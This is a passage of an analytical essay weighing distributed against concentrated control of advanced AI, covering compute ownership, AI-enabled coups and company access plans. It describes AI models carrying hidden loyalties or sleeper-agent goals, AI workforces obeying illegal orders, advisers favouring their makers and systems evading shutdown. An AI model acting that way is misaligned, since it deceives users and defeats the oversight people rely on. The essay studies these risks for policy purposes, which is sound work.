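# Distributed control of advanced AI as an alternative to concentrated control

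## Background: what it means to distribute control over AI

Proposals for distributed control of advanced AI would let many people use powerful AI systems, or take part in decisions about them, without letting any person or small group dominate the rest. Advanced AI means AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at most intellectual work, including AI research. Some proposals rely on companies that sell access to everyone, others on models that anybody can download, and others on rules that let a powerful system act only when several independent parties agree.

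One risk is concentration of power, in which one person or a small group can override everyone else and nobody can remove them. A government or company might reach that position if it alone held advanced AI. The other risk is a catastrophe caused by some of the many people who hold advanced AI. If everyone has it, some may use it for mass harm, and competitors may hand more and more decisions to their AI systems until humans are no longer in control. Researchers use the term "proliferation" for the spread of a dangerous capability to many independent holders.

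Reducing either the risk of misuse or the risk of concentrated power tends to increase the other. To keep a capability away from most people, somebody has to decide who may have it, look for those who build it in secret, and stop them. Anyone who can do all of that worldwide already holds much of the power that opponents of concentration fear. The obvious way to prevent a monopoly is to distribute the capability, but each new holder is another person who might do harm with it. As an illustration, suppose each holder has a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others, and nobody can block the attempt. The yearly risk of a catastrophe is then about 0.1 per cent with a thousand holders and about 63 per cent with a million. Good defences could change these figures completely, but without them even very rare bad intentions matter once there are many holders.

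*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could bring down civilisation, treats neither concentrated access nor wide diffusion as "automatically safe". It also sensibly holds that concentration alone does not establish catastrophe, so anyone who predicts one has to explain how influence turns harmful and why the available means of correction fail. It seems fair to ask the same of people who predict catastrophe from diffusion.

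### Models, weights and compute

An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs, such as a typed question, into outputs, such as an answer or a piece of working code. Programmers train a model by running huge quantities of text and other data through it and repeatedly adjusting the numbers inside it, called weights, until the outputs improve. They do not write its behaviour line by line. Compute is the chips and processing power needed to train and run a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable at a given time, at hundreds of millions of dollars. It describes a first stage of training that takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

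The finished weights, by contrast, are a file. Whoever has the file can copy it, alter it and, given enough hardware, run it. Once copies are in circulation, nobody can recall them all. Much of the argument about distribution arises because few organisations can afford to produce a frontier model, but a great many people could use a copy.

Alignment is the task of getting an AI to pursue the goals that its developers or users intend. Misuse is deliberate harm that a person does with the help of an AI that works as that person wishes. An AI that evades its owner's order to shut down is misaligned, while one that helps its owner design a poison is being misused. Bengio and colleagues note that "alignment" can refer to the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. The choice matters here because a model that is fully aligned with its user will help even a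 malicious one. Developers therefore add safeguards, such as training that makes a model refuse certain requests and filters that block dangerous outputs. People who hold the weights can remove these safeguards far more easily than customers of a closed service can get around them.

### Use, possession, building and deciding

Calls to "democratise" or "decentralise" AI often mean different things. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) identifies four common meanings of "democratising AI", used especially by AI companies: spreading its use, its development, its profits and its governance. A slightly different division is more useful for discussing who controls powerful AI. It leaves out profits, because a company could pay everyone a dividend and still make every decision alone. It also splits development in two, because having a finished model is very different from being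 able to train the next one. The resulting four categories are the use of a model, possession of its weights, the ability to build models, and the right to decide what a powerful system may do.

A chatbot subscriber can use a model but has nothing else on that list. The model runs on the provider's computers and she never receives the weights, so the provider can change the model, restrict it or close her account. She could not train a comparable model herself. She also has no say in what the provider does with the system, or with any stronger one it keeps for its own staff.

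Hosted access lets people use a model without possessing it, because the model stays on its provider's computers. It includes phone apps, programming interfaces, and services that let customers adjust a model with their own data. An open-weight model has weights that anyone may download. The two differ in whether anyone can take the model back, and a developer's stated policy does not always determine that. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers it approved case by case, but Seger and colleagues recount that the weights leaked onto a public file-sharing network about a week later.

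The ability to build AI is harder to spread. In one attempt, more than 1,000 volunteers spent about a year developing BLOOM, a language model covering 46 languages, with funding from the French government and coordination by the company Hugging Face. Developers can also use distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. This can be cheap, but the stronger model must already exist, so distillation helps developers catch up more than it helps them lead. New training methods could reduce the dependence on giant data centres. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two approaches that policy debates often conflate. Distributed training spreads one training run over several clusters of chips, which a single company might own. Decentralised training pools the machines of a community of contributors. Only decentralised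 training lets more people take part in building models. Kryś and colleagues grant that it might ease harmful concentrations of power, but they expect these trends to make proliferation more likely and training runs harder to detect or shut down.

Influence over decisions is also easy to confuse with the right to make them. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees petitioned against the use of their technology in autonomous warfare, and management gave up a military contract. Clifton, Blythman and Tulusan point out in *Is Decentralized AI Safer?* (2022) that the employees had no real vote, so the company could reverse the decision at any time. Unlike the subscriber, a regulator with the legal power to forbid a dangerous deployment can make decisions without using, holding or building anything.

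These four things can also conflict. If the public has a real say and prefers to restrict some kinds of AI, then sharing the right to decide means fewer people can use or possess them. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI tool for discovering drugs. Few people outside pharmaceutical research would gain much from running it, and anyone who ran it could use it to find new toxins. A small number of licensed users could run the tool while everyone in need received the medicines. Seger and colleagues conclude that the governance question comes before the others, since wide access is desirable only where the people it affects would want it. That seems right, but it leaves open who enforces the public's choice and what stops the enforcer from keeping the tool for itself.

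### The debate of 2015 to 2017

The modern argument started with the founding of OpenAI in December 2015. It was then a non-profit laboratory with $1 billion committed by backers including Elon Musk and Sam Altman. In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) promised to share any patents with the world and to encourage its researchers to publish. Its website at the launch, as quoted in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015), gave its aim as AI "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The version now on OpenAI's website lacks the word "safely".

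Musk and Altman wanted to prevent a monopoly. The journalist Steven Levy asked them whether open AI would also empower a "Dr. Evil". Altman answered that most people are good and that many AIs together would stop the occasional bad actor. But if a single AI vastly more powerful than everything else went wrong or fell into the wrong hands, he said, nothing could counteract it. His answer assumes that AIs do what their owners want and that defenders can keep up with attackers.

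Six days after the launch, the blogger Scott Alexander published *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) on Slate Star Codex. His main objection was that Musk and Altman were discussing who would use superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks) as if somebody would certainly be able to control it. He argued that if careful developers publish their results, others can use them without taking time for testing, which lets "the most careless person in the world" set the pace. He also thought that AI might go from well below human level to far above it in a very short time, a "hard takeoff", which would leave no period in which ordinary people owned AIs that could hold one another in check.

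Alexander conceded that OpenAI's plan made most sense if progress was slow and control was easy, so his disagreement with the founders was largely about facts that nobody then knew. He dealt less thoroughly with the risk of concentrated control. He expected governments to break up or regulate any company that grew too strong, and observed that the United States mostly failed to press its advantage when it alone had nuclear weapons. Neither point is much reassurance about a government that keeps advanced AI for itself. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard took the other side in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), defending open-source AI and hoping to turn public opinion against large, secret AI projects.

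OpenAI's leadership had already accepted part of Alexander's case. Its research director, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to Musk that if a hard takeoff occurs and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then releasing everything helps "someone unscrupulous" with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind (quoted in Willison, 2024). He concluded that it would make sense for OpenAI to become less open as it neared its goal. Musk replied "Yup" on 2 January 2016, according to court documents published by Internal Tech Emails. By June of that year, OpenAI (2016) described its mission as spreading the benefits of AI widely. A developer can attempt this while keeping the weights, the know-how and the decisions to itself.

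*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, separates the control problem (how to design AI systems that do what their designers intend) from the political problem (how to ensure that the people who gain power from such AI use it for the common good). Bostrom argued that openness about code and science makes it less likely that a small group monopolises the benefits, but also makes the race to build advanced AI closer. If a control method needs six months of extra work after the AI is finished, a leader with rivals close behind would lose the lead by stopping to do that work, and if enough teams are competing, at least one will probably go ahead without it.

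Bostrom also doubted that many AIs would reliably keep one another in check. AIs built from the same published design might all have the same flaw, and even a stable balance among AIs might not favour humans. Competition among many modern humans, for example, did little to help the other hominid species that once shared the planet.

Openness may not spread the ability to build advanced AI. Bostrom offers a toy model, which he calls too simple to be realistic. An AI requires *k* key ideas, and a lone researcher working for *y* years finds any given idea with probability *p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*), where *r* is the rate of discovery per researcher-year. A group of *n* researchers finds it with probability *q* = 1 − e^(−*rny*). If each must find every idea without outside help, the group is (*q*/*p*)^*k* times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher. With *ry* = 0.1, ten researchers in the group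 and five ideas to find, that ratio is about 13,000. If open publication has already supplied four of the five ideas, the ratio falls to between six and seven. Openness therefore favours small teams where ideas are the bottleneck, and could even raise the chance that one of them gains control of the future. Where hardware is the bottleneck, success depends on compute even if ideas are shared, and compute tends to go to those who already have wealth or state power. The present cost of frontier models suggests that hardware matters a great deal, in which case publishing everything would still leave most people unable to build one.

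Bostrom thought that sharing safety techniques was almost entirely good and that openness about goals and plans was generally welcome. But he saw a problem with starting open and closing later, which is roughly what Sutskever had proposed. If a developer can reverse its policy of openness, the policy is not a credible promise to share the results.

### Four tests for any arrangement

OpenAI's founders and their critics argued mostly about publication and secrecy. Most current proposals fall somewhere between the two, and readers learn little from the word "distributed" unless they know which of the four things a proposal spreads and to whom. Four questions help in comparing the proposals.

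- Who could abuse the arrangement? The candidates include the provider, the state that regulates the provider, any single user, and a coalition of keyholders.
- Who could stop the abuse, and by what means? A right to object is worth little if the objector cannot see what is happening, or cannot act before the harm is done.
- What freedom do users keep? They may be able to use a model privately, modify it, or leave for another provider, and they may lose all of this at someone else's decision.
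- Which safety problem does the arrangement assume that someone has already solved? It may need AIs that reliably obey their owners, safeguards that a determined user cannot remove, or defences that outpace attacks.

OpenAI's 2015 plan would have allowed a great deal of freedom, since anyone could have taken the results and modified them without permission. Anyone with enough hardware could also have abused them. Only other owners of AI could have stopped the abuse, and only if their own systems obeyed them.

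## How advanced AI could put power in few hands

Rulers have always needed other people to carry weapons, staff offices and pay taxes, and these people may refuse if a ruler asks too much of them. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) treats this dependence as the basis of political power. He cites David Hume's observation that rulers have only opinion to support them, and describes the modern state as the result of long bargaining in which ordinary people had labour and consent to offer.

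Advanced AI could make a ruler less dependent on people's cooperation and taxes. If autonomous weapons do the work of soldiers and police, a government can use force without persuading anyone to fight for it. If software runs the bureaucracy, there may be no official left to delay an order or leak it. If most public revenue comes from data centres, a government has little to fear from taxpayers who stop paying. Ball warns that people could lose their power even while they still voted for their representatives.

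Ball works for OpenAI, which sells access to AI and published the post on its blog with a note that the views are his. He rejects the most radical forms of decentralisation and prefers a balance in which no small set of actors can dominate the rest. That conclusion suits OpenAI, which keeps the weights of its strongest models private. But his point about soldiers and taxpayers holds without that conclusion, and he also applies it to companies, writing that no single firm or oligopoly should control the economy.

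Human refusal is an imperfect safeguard even now. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives the example of the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when the two most senior officials of the US Justice Department left office rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. The next in line carried out the order, but the public learned from the departures that something was wrong, and Nixon resigned within a year. The public would get no such warning from an AI system that simply obeyed.

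### A small lead that grows

Replacing soldiers and officials with AI would mainly help people who already govern. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces stronger AI, and the stronger AI repeats the process, could give a company or a government project more power than anyone else.

Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 the biggest AI company could run between one million and ten billion AI workers, if AI made as good use of each operation as a human brain does. The company may by then have computing power equal to 100 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each chip performs about 2 × 10^15 operations per second, so at 40 per cent utilisation the total is roughly 10^23 per second. Estimates for the brain run from 10^13 to 10^17 per second. Each AI worker would be active for all 8,760 hours of the year, while an average American employee works about 1,800.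 The estimate is so wide that it gives only a rough idea of scale, but even a million researchers would be far more than any AI company employs.

They also cite an estimate by Davidson of how fast such a workforce might improve AI. He gives a 40 per cent chance that, in the first four months after AI completely takes over AI research, better software alone would bring as much progress as three years at recent rates. Three years is about the time between GPT-2, which could barely keep a paragraph coherent, and ChatGPT. Davidson therefore thinks slower progress is more likely than not.

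Suppose the leading project has a rival four months behind. At ordinary speed, the difference between their models would be modest. In Davidson's fast case, the leader would be three years' worth of progress ahead by the day the rival automated its own research. The rival might then make the same gains four months after the leader did, so the gap in time need not widen. The danger is that the leader could use those months to secure its lead. Davidson and colleagues suggest that it might buy up chips, lobby for restrictions on competitors in the name of national security, or sabotage their training runs. If it did none of this, or if improvements soon became harder to find, the others could catch up.

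The public would be further behind than the rival. Companies use new models internally for months before they release them. OpenAI demonstrated o3 in December 2024 and had still not released it when Davidson and colleagues published in April 2025. If progress were very fast, the same delay would leave a company's customers several generations of AI behind its staff.

### The cost of the frontier and who holds the chips

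Even if AI research never accelerates in this way, few organisations can pay for a frontier model. According to Davidson and colleagues, the cost of developing one rises about 2.5 times a year, while the compute needed to reach any fixed level of performance falls to a third each year. After two years, a new frontier model costs about six times as much, but matching the old one takes only a ninth of the compute. Followers can therefore do well without ever reaching the frontier. Davidson and colleagues compare frontier AI development to a natural monopoly, since the initial outlay is enormous and each extra customer costs little to serve. They also think that governments may merge projects to keep the technology from terrorists and rival states.

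They expect the number of frontier projects to shrink, but acknowledge evidence against this. By their count, four developers produced the models with the highest training costs between 2000 and 2020, and more than twenty have done so since. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 came close to the leading models with relatively little compute. Thieves may also copy model weights, and rising profits may attract new companies. They consider these trends weaker than those towards concentration.

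Ownership of AI chips is already concentrated. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. It estimates that all Chinese companies combined owned just over 5 per cent, less than any one of the largest American owners. These percentages are approximate because the data miss some chips and rate each chip by its peak speed.

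The companies that own the chips are often different from those that build the best-known models. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI's use at 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working supply at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably use less than half. These figures are tentative, and some of the evidence comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in the comparison. OpenAI disclosed the power capacity behind the estimate of its own use, and the estimate for Anthropic relies partly on an internal OpenAI memo.

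OpenAI's compute has been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's total AI compute has been tripling. In an illustrative calculation by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a fifth of the total and quadruple their compute each year while the total triples. They would then hold two fifths after two and a half years and about four fifths after five, though Epoch AI calls this calculation naive. Spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and once the leading developers had most of the supply, their compute could keep quadrupling only if the whole industry's did.

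Renting computing power gives outsiders some leverage over AI developers, because a cloud company could in principle cut off a developer that was abusing its models. But there are few suppliers, and some of them compete with their customers. Google supplies Anthropic and builds rival models, and xAI has agreed to rent Anthropic an entire data centre and part of another for up to $15 billion a year. A supplier that depends on such a contract has a strong reason not to scrutinise its customer closely.

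The usage figures are harder to interpret because some count users and others count visits. Hale (2026), in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, reported in June that ChatGPT no longer had half of all AI assistant users. Monavista Daily's *ChatGPT потерял половину рынка из-за Gemini и Claude* (2026) cites data from the market research firm Sensor Tower showing that ChatGPT held more than half until January but had dropped to 46.4 per cent by the start of summer, against 27.7 for Google's Gemini, 10.3 for Anthropic's Claude, and under 5 for every other company. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports an estimate that ChatGPT received more than four fifths of all visits to six chatbots in September. These figures can both be true because a person who opens Gemini once a month counts as one user, just like a person who opens ChatGPT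 every hour. By either measure, three companies run the assistants that most people use.

However, market share is a poor guide to who could seize power, because a little-known system inside an army or a laboratory may have no competitors, even if popular chatbots have many.

### AI-enabled coups

A rich company must still obey the courts, and a president must leave office when the term ends. Davidson and colleagues describe how a small group, or even one person, might escape such limits by using AI that surpasses top human experts at tasks such as strategy, hacking and weapons design. They identify three things that would make a coup easier.

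- **AI workforces loyal to one leader.** An army might train its robots to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. In some situations the robots would then obey an illegal order. A company might train its AI engineers to follow any lawful instruction, including instructions that help prepare a coup without breaking any law.
- **Hidden loyalties.** The head of an AI company could have its systems build a secret allegiance into the next generation of models. Those models would pass it on to their successors, and eventually an army might buy them.
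- **Exclusive access to powerful capabilities.** Executives or senior officials could demand unrestricted use of the best models on grounds of security or productivity. Once AI does the research, they may no longer need human researchers who have the same access.

Researchers have trained "sleeper agents", models that hide their real goals until they can act on them. But Davidson and colleagues concede that such deception was still basic and easy to discover in 2025, and that building a hidden loyalty into a well-known model would have taken a lot of technical work that coworkers would probably notice. They expect automated research to remove that obstacle. Detection methods should improve too, so whether hidden loyalties are caught may depend on whether auditors have AI as good as that of the company they are auditing.

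Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the armed forces stayed out of it, so a plotter would not need the whole army. Soldiers in mature democracies almost never go along with coup attempts, but fully automated forces would remove that protection.

Advanced AI could put power in few hands whether or not developers solve alignment. If they solve it, they can align an AI with either one person or the public good. If they fail without noticing, someone might seize power using AI systems that later take it for themselves.

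Seizing one government would not give a group control of the whole world. Hadshar (2025), in *Extreme power concentration*, notes that no country now earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company as much as 1 per cent. She thinks a leader in AI could perhaps outgrow the rest of the world, or control so much of the information people receive that they fail to see what is happening. In her fictional scenario, citizens ask their personal AI advisers about a dangerous merger, and the advisers, which run on models from the merging companies, recommend it. Hadshar also describes forces that could work against concentration. Commercial competition may keep giving consumers better models, AI could make government more transparent, and rapid self-improvement may never start. She also co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, so her article develops the same case but is not independent support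 for it.

Davidson and colleagues argue that AI systems should follow the law and refuse to help anyone build hidden loyalties into AI. No single official should control enough military AI to stage a coup, and armies should buy from several independent developers so that one compromised supplier cannot compromise all of their systems. They also recommend that developers audit their models for hidden loyalties, maintain security that also constrains their own executives, and tell outsiders what their systems can do. Governments should avoid merging all frontier AI development into one project unless they need to do so to reduce other risks.

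They would also share some capabilities. Ideally, the public would get AI that is good at strategy and general intellectual work. If that proved too dangerous, auditors, legislators and many people within the companies should still have it. They do not propose publishing tools for hacking or weapons design. Sharing capabilities this way would distribute power among institutions that can watch one another, but most individuals would still depend on those institutions to act.

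The safeguards have an obvious weakness, which is that a leader on the way to absolute power may be able to remove them. Davidson and colleagues answer that no single party can change some of them, such as the terms of a contract between a government and its supplier. They add that many leaders would take power if it were easy to get but would not work for years to get it. That is a good reason to act early. They also argue that even powerful people should want protection, because nobody knows who will end up with the most power. This seems less convincing once somebody has a clear lead.

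### States that do not need their people's work

People can also lose influence gradually, without a coup or any other power grab, and rulers could neglect them. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that governments build schools and roads partly because educated, healthy people produce more and pay more tax, and partly because citizens can vote leaders out or rise against them. If AI can do nearly all the work, the financial reason disappears. Parents may still prefer human teachers, but the state no longer earns anything by paying for them. A state that taxed its AI companies heavily to support its citizens might also fall behind one that did not.

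Drago and Laine base this on the experience of states that live off oil or minerals. These states tend to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse. The Democratic Republic of Congo has untapped minerals worth an estimated $24 trillion, but nearly three quarters of its people live on less than $2.15 a day. War and political upheaval also contributed to that poverty, so the incentive alone does not explain it.

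The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea. The two countries had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, a little over $8,000 a year, and a single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 in 2010, and most people remained extremely poor. Income that does not depend on the people's work therefore allows a ruler to neglect them but does not force him to.

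Eibl and Hertog explain such differences largely by the threat of revolt: autocrats who feared an uprising built welfare states to prevent one. Drago and Laine doubt that this threat would work once AI could spot nearly all serious opposition and cheap drones could defeat it. If they are right, people will lose this means of securing decent treatment, which worked in Oman, just when they need it most.

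Norway, by contrast, has great oil wealth and treats its citizens very well, but it had a stable democracy and a competent civil service long before it found oil. A study that Drago and Laine cite found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. This suggests that institutions can survive such wealth if they are strong before it arrives. But Norway still relied on human soldiers, officials and workers, so its example cannot show what happens when a state needs none of them.

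Drago and Laine recommend protecting the world against AI catastrophes, putting AI that assists people into their hands, and strengthening democratic institutions. Drago co-founded the AI company Workshop Labs, so he has a commercial interest in the second recommendation. The two say the curse they predict will be taking hold if ordinary states begin to get most of their revenue from AI companies and little from wages. For comparison, taxes on companies supplied 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, whereas Saudi Arabia gets about 75 per cent of its revenue from oil.

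Past technologies have both concentrated power and spread it. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could fight with it, and they dominated the battlefield. Iron later made it possible to arm whole infantries, and economic inequality fell. AI resembles both metals, because the newest models are very expensive to build but older capabilities soon become cheap.

### Would secure power improve a ruler?

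All of this assumes that a ruler without checks would treat people badly. There is a serious case that they would not, at least if they had a loyal superintelligence and no rivals.

The case starts from the premise that most people, including most who reach high office, wish others more good than ill. Past rulers did harm mainly because they were afraid, short of resources or badly informed. A king who was overthrown might be killed, so he crushed anyone who looked like a threat. Leopold II of Belgium brutalised the Congo for rubber. Officials told dictators what they wanted to hear. In the Soviet Union, a regional party chief promised Khrushchev that he would triple meat production, and slaughtered so many animals that output later collapsed.

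A ruler with a superintelligence would be safe, would have more wealth than he could use, and could get an honest answer to any question. Making everyone else rich would cost him almost nothing. The argument also depends on people tending to become kinder when they are safe and comfortable, so that security and truthful advice would improve the average ruler over decades or centuries. Someone who accepts this argument might still put the risk of a very bad outcome at 1 to 10 per cent, because a few people enjoy cruelty or feel no empathy, and struggles for power may favour them. That person might nevertheless prefer one secure ruler, believing that a world where many people hold AI that can invent new weapons would be unstable.

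The reply is that rulers' treatment of their subjects has depended mostly on how much power they had over them. Leopold II was a tolerable king to the Belgians, who could hold him to account, but he ruined the Congolese, who had no such check on him. Subjects are no safer when a ruler doesn't need their labour. The early United States had no need of Native Americans' labour and took their land. A ruler with unlimited resources could spare some for everyone, but he might equally prefer to spend them on people or creatures he liked more. If he had strong religious or political convictions, he could impose them on everyone while meaning well.

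The claim that AI would give a ruler honest advice is probably the weakest part of the case. Rulers have usually preferred people who agree with them, and a ruler who chooses his own AI can choose one that flatters him. A defender can answer that the ruler would have to ask for flattery and would remember asking. That is some protection against self-deception, but people often seek out those who agree with them without feeling that they have given up the truth. Also, if several rulers compete, those who spend the least on their subjects may have the most resources left to defeat their rivals.

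We cannot tell from history how a ruler with superintelligence would behave, because nobody has ever held that kind of power. Every past ruler grew old, had rivals and needed other people's cooperation. Leopold II behaved decently in Belgium, where he was accountable, and atrociously in the Congo, where he was not, which counts against relying on character alone. But he also had a financial motive in the Congo that a ruler with superintelligence would lack, so the comparison does not separate the effect of power from the effect of greed. Laboratory experiments that give volunteers a little authority for an hour or so reveal next to nothing about a century of absolute rule.

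It is also hard to predict what kind of person would take power this way. The average person may well be kind, but coup leaders are not a random sample of people. Voters can replace a bad president at the next election, whereas a bad ruler whom nobody can remove could stay for as long as his AI keeps him in power. Even a 1 per cent risk of such a ruler would therefore be very high, because people may get to choose only once, if at all.

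## Access for everyone through companies that keep the model

Leading AI companies say they can prevent a concentration of power by giving everyone access to their models. Their plans rely mostly on hosted access, in which the company keeps the weights and customers send it requests.

Customers send requests over the internet to the provider's data centre, where safeguards determine whether they get an answer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes these safeguards for Fable 5, a model with strong hacking abilities. Anthropic has trained the model to decline dangerous requests. Smaller AI systems called classifiers also check requests and answers for signs of a harmful cybersecurity task. If they detect one, they block the answer, and an older, weaker model handles the request instead. Anthropic also looks for patterns of misuse afterwards, and keeps Fable customers' data for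 30 days to study attempts to get round the safeguards. Like any provider of a hosted model, it can also limit or end a customer's access.

Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, because looser classifiers would miss more attacks. When attacks are rare, even a small error rate blocks far more harmless requests than attacks. Suppose that ten in every million requests are attacks, and that a classifier catches 99 per cent of them but also blocks 1 per cent of everything else. For every million requests, it would block about ten attacks and about 10,000 harmless requests.

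### Zuckerberg's balance of power

Mark Zuckerberg, who controls Meta, defended wide access in the company's *The Future is for Everyone*, published on 10 August 2026. He calls balance of power "the foundation of safety" and argues that no single superintelligence could be benevolent to everyone, because people want conflicting things. He would rather give each person an AI agent that pursues that person's goals, and let the agents check one another as competing people and institutions do now. For example, someone with the only superintelligent lawyer would win cases they ought to lose, but Zuckerberg thinks the courts would be fairer than they are today if everyone had one.

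The lawyer example works less well if one company, such as Meta, supplies all the lawyers. A customer who wanted to sue Meta would depend on a lawyer that Meta runs and could alter without telling her. She might be evenly matched against any other customer but have little chance against Meta.

Most of what Zuckerberg promises would let people use AI more without giving them control over it. Billions of people would get free versions. Those who wanted more compute would bid for it in an auction, which he says would direct capacity to whatever people collectively find most valuable. But an auction allocates compute by what people will pay, so a rich customer can outbid a poorer one whose task is more urgent. Meta would also decide how much compute to offer. Zuckerberg wants agents to serve their users' goals rather than the company's, within "important legal and safety boundaries", but Meta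 would set many of those boundaries.

A few of the measures would move some control:

- **Private mode.** Neither Meta nor any other provider could read what a person tells her agent. This would be a large change, since Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that Meta AI's current policies let the company train on nearly every interaction, though it recently added an incognito mode. Meta could no longer use a person's secrets against her or pass them to a government, but it could still withdraw the agent. It would also lose the records that Anthropic relies on to investigate misuse.
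- **Open-weight models.** Meta could not take these back, but Zuckerberg promises to release only "some" models this way.
- **Approval by the board.** Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releases and check each model against them. This takes some decisions away from Zuckerberg, but a controlling shareholder can normally replace directors who displease him. The directors' new powers also cover only releases, and would not limit what Meta does with a model internally.
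- **Early access for the government.** Leading developers would give the US government unfinished versions of new models and engineers to help it repair vulnerable systems. Zuckerberg accepts that the government might get "some period of advantage" from this. It could help with defence, but it moves power to the state rather than to individuals.

Zuckerberg acknowledges that a recursively self-improving AI might get 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt of power, and could then outmatch everyone else combined while using a fraction of the world's compute. His remedy, and his most ambitious commitment, is for Meta, other developers and cloud companies to build enough compute to stay competitive in self-improvement and still devote "the significant majority" of it to people's own goals.

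That remedy does not fit the danger he describes. Suppose the self-improving system runs on a share *s* of all compute and uses it *m* times as efficiently as everything else. It has more effective capacity than the rest combined when *sm* > 1 − *s*, or *s* > 1/(1 + *m*). If *m* is 100, just under 1 per cent of the compute is enough. If 90 per cent were reserved for the public and 10 per cent for the system, the system would still have about 11 times the effective capacity of everyone else. The public would keep its advantage only if its agents received the same efficiency gains almost immediately. Meta offers no deadline for passing on those gains and names no outsider who would check that it had done so.

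Zuckerberg also argues that people will not hand sensitive tasks to agents they distrust, so once billions of people use and scrutinise agents for such tasks, developers will have solved alignment with individuals' interests. This conclusion seems hasty, because adoption shows only that agents perform well enough in ordinary use, and an agent with a hidden loyalty could do that for years. Agents that are faithful to their owners would also help malicious owners do harm.

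Zuckerberg's critics focused on control. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, quote Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that wants a pause in advanced AI development. AI models, including one of Meta's, had recently hacked other companies at least three times, and Aguirre asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far more capable. The journalist Casey Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, objects in Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* that Zuckerberg has no plan for irreversible harm, such as an engineered pandemic. Zuckerberg does discuss biological weapons, but he proposes to change strategy if harmful examples appear, which might be too late in the case of a pandemic.

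### OpenAI's promises and shares of compute

OpenAI also promises wide access, and says more about who should make decisions. In *Our principles*, published on 26 April, Altman (2026) contrasts a future in which a few companies control superintelligence with one in which people hold power "in a decentralized way". He wants key decisions about AI to be made through democratic processes, not by AI laboratories alone. That would move control, because the public could then overrule OpenAI. But he does not name a decision that OpenAI would give up or a body that would make it instead. He also expects that OpenAI may at some point have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience", and promises only to be open about such changes.

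Six weeks later, in *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) set the goal of giving everyone on Earth a "personal AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work). They also called for an international organisation that could coordinate the leading developers and make it possible to slow them down. Such an organisation would take real authority from companies but would not give it to their customers.

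OpenAI does not promise everyone its best model. In its April policy paper, quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, it accepts that safety may require controls on some systems and says that taking part in the economy should depend on having useful, affordable AI rather than the most powerful models. This is a reasonable way to share prosperity but a weaker way to share power, because people with the ordinary model would have to rely on the good behaviour of those with the best one. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* points out that Altman's alternative to concentration is access for users, with no mention of many competing providers, so OpenAI could remain at the centre.

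Some proposals would give people a share of the computing power itself. In 2024, Altman suggested a "universal basic compute" that would give everyone a slice of the compute behind a future model, GPT-7. According to Business Insider's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income*, people could use their slice, sell it or donate it to cancer research. Weeks reports in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net* that Altman has since spoken of collective ownership "in compute or in equities".

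Each person's slice could be small. Davidson and colleagues imagined the biggest AI company having compute equivalent to 100 million H100 chips. Divided equally among eight billion people, that compute would give each person one eightieth of a chip, or a whole chip for 18 minutes a day. Many poor people would sensibly sell their slices to large companies. The sales would bring the sellers income but concentrate the use of the compute again. Those who kept their slices would still need the provider's permission to run GPT-7 on them, because the provider would hold the weights.

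A share in the profits has the same limitation. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund, partly financed by AI companies, that would invest in the AI economy and pay the returns to American citizens. The payments could make people less dependent on an employer, which would have some political value, but they carry no right to vote on what the companies do. Weeks objects that such schemes could make citizens dependent on corporations, and prefers redistribution through legislation and progressive taxes. A compute share would distribute control only if it came with legal rights, such as a right for shareholders to refuse certain uses of the machines.

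### Riskier abilities for approved users

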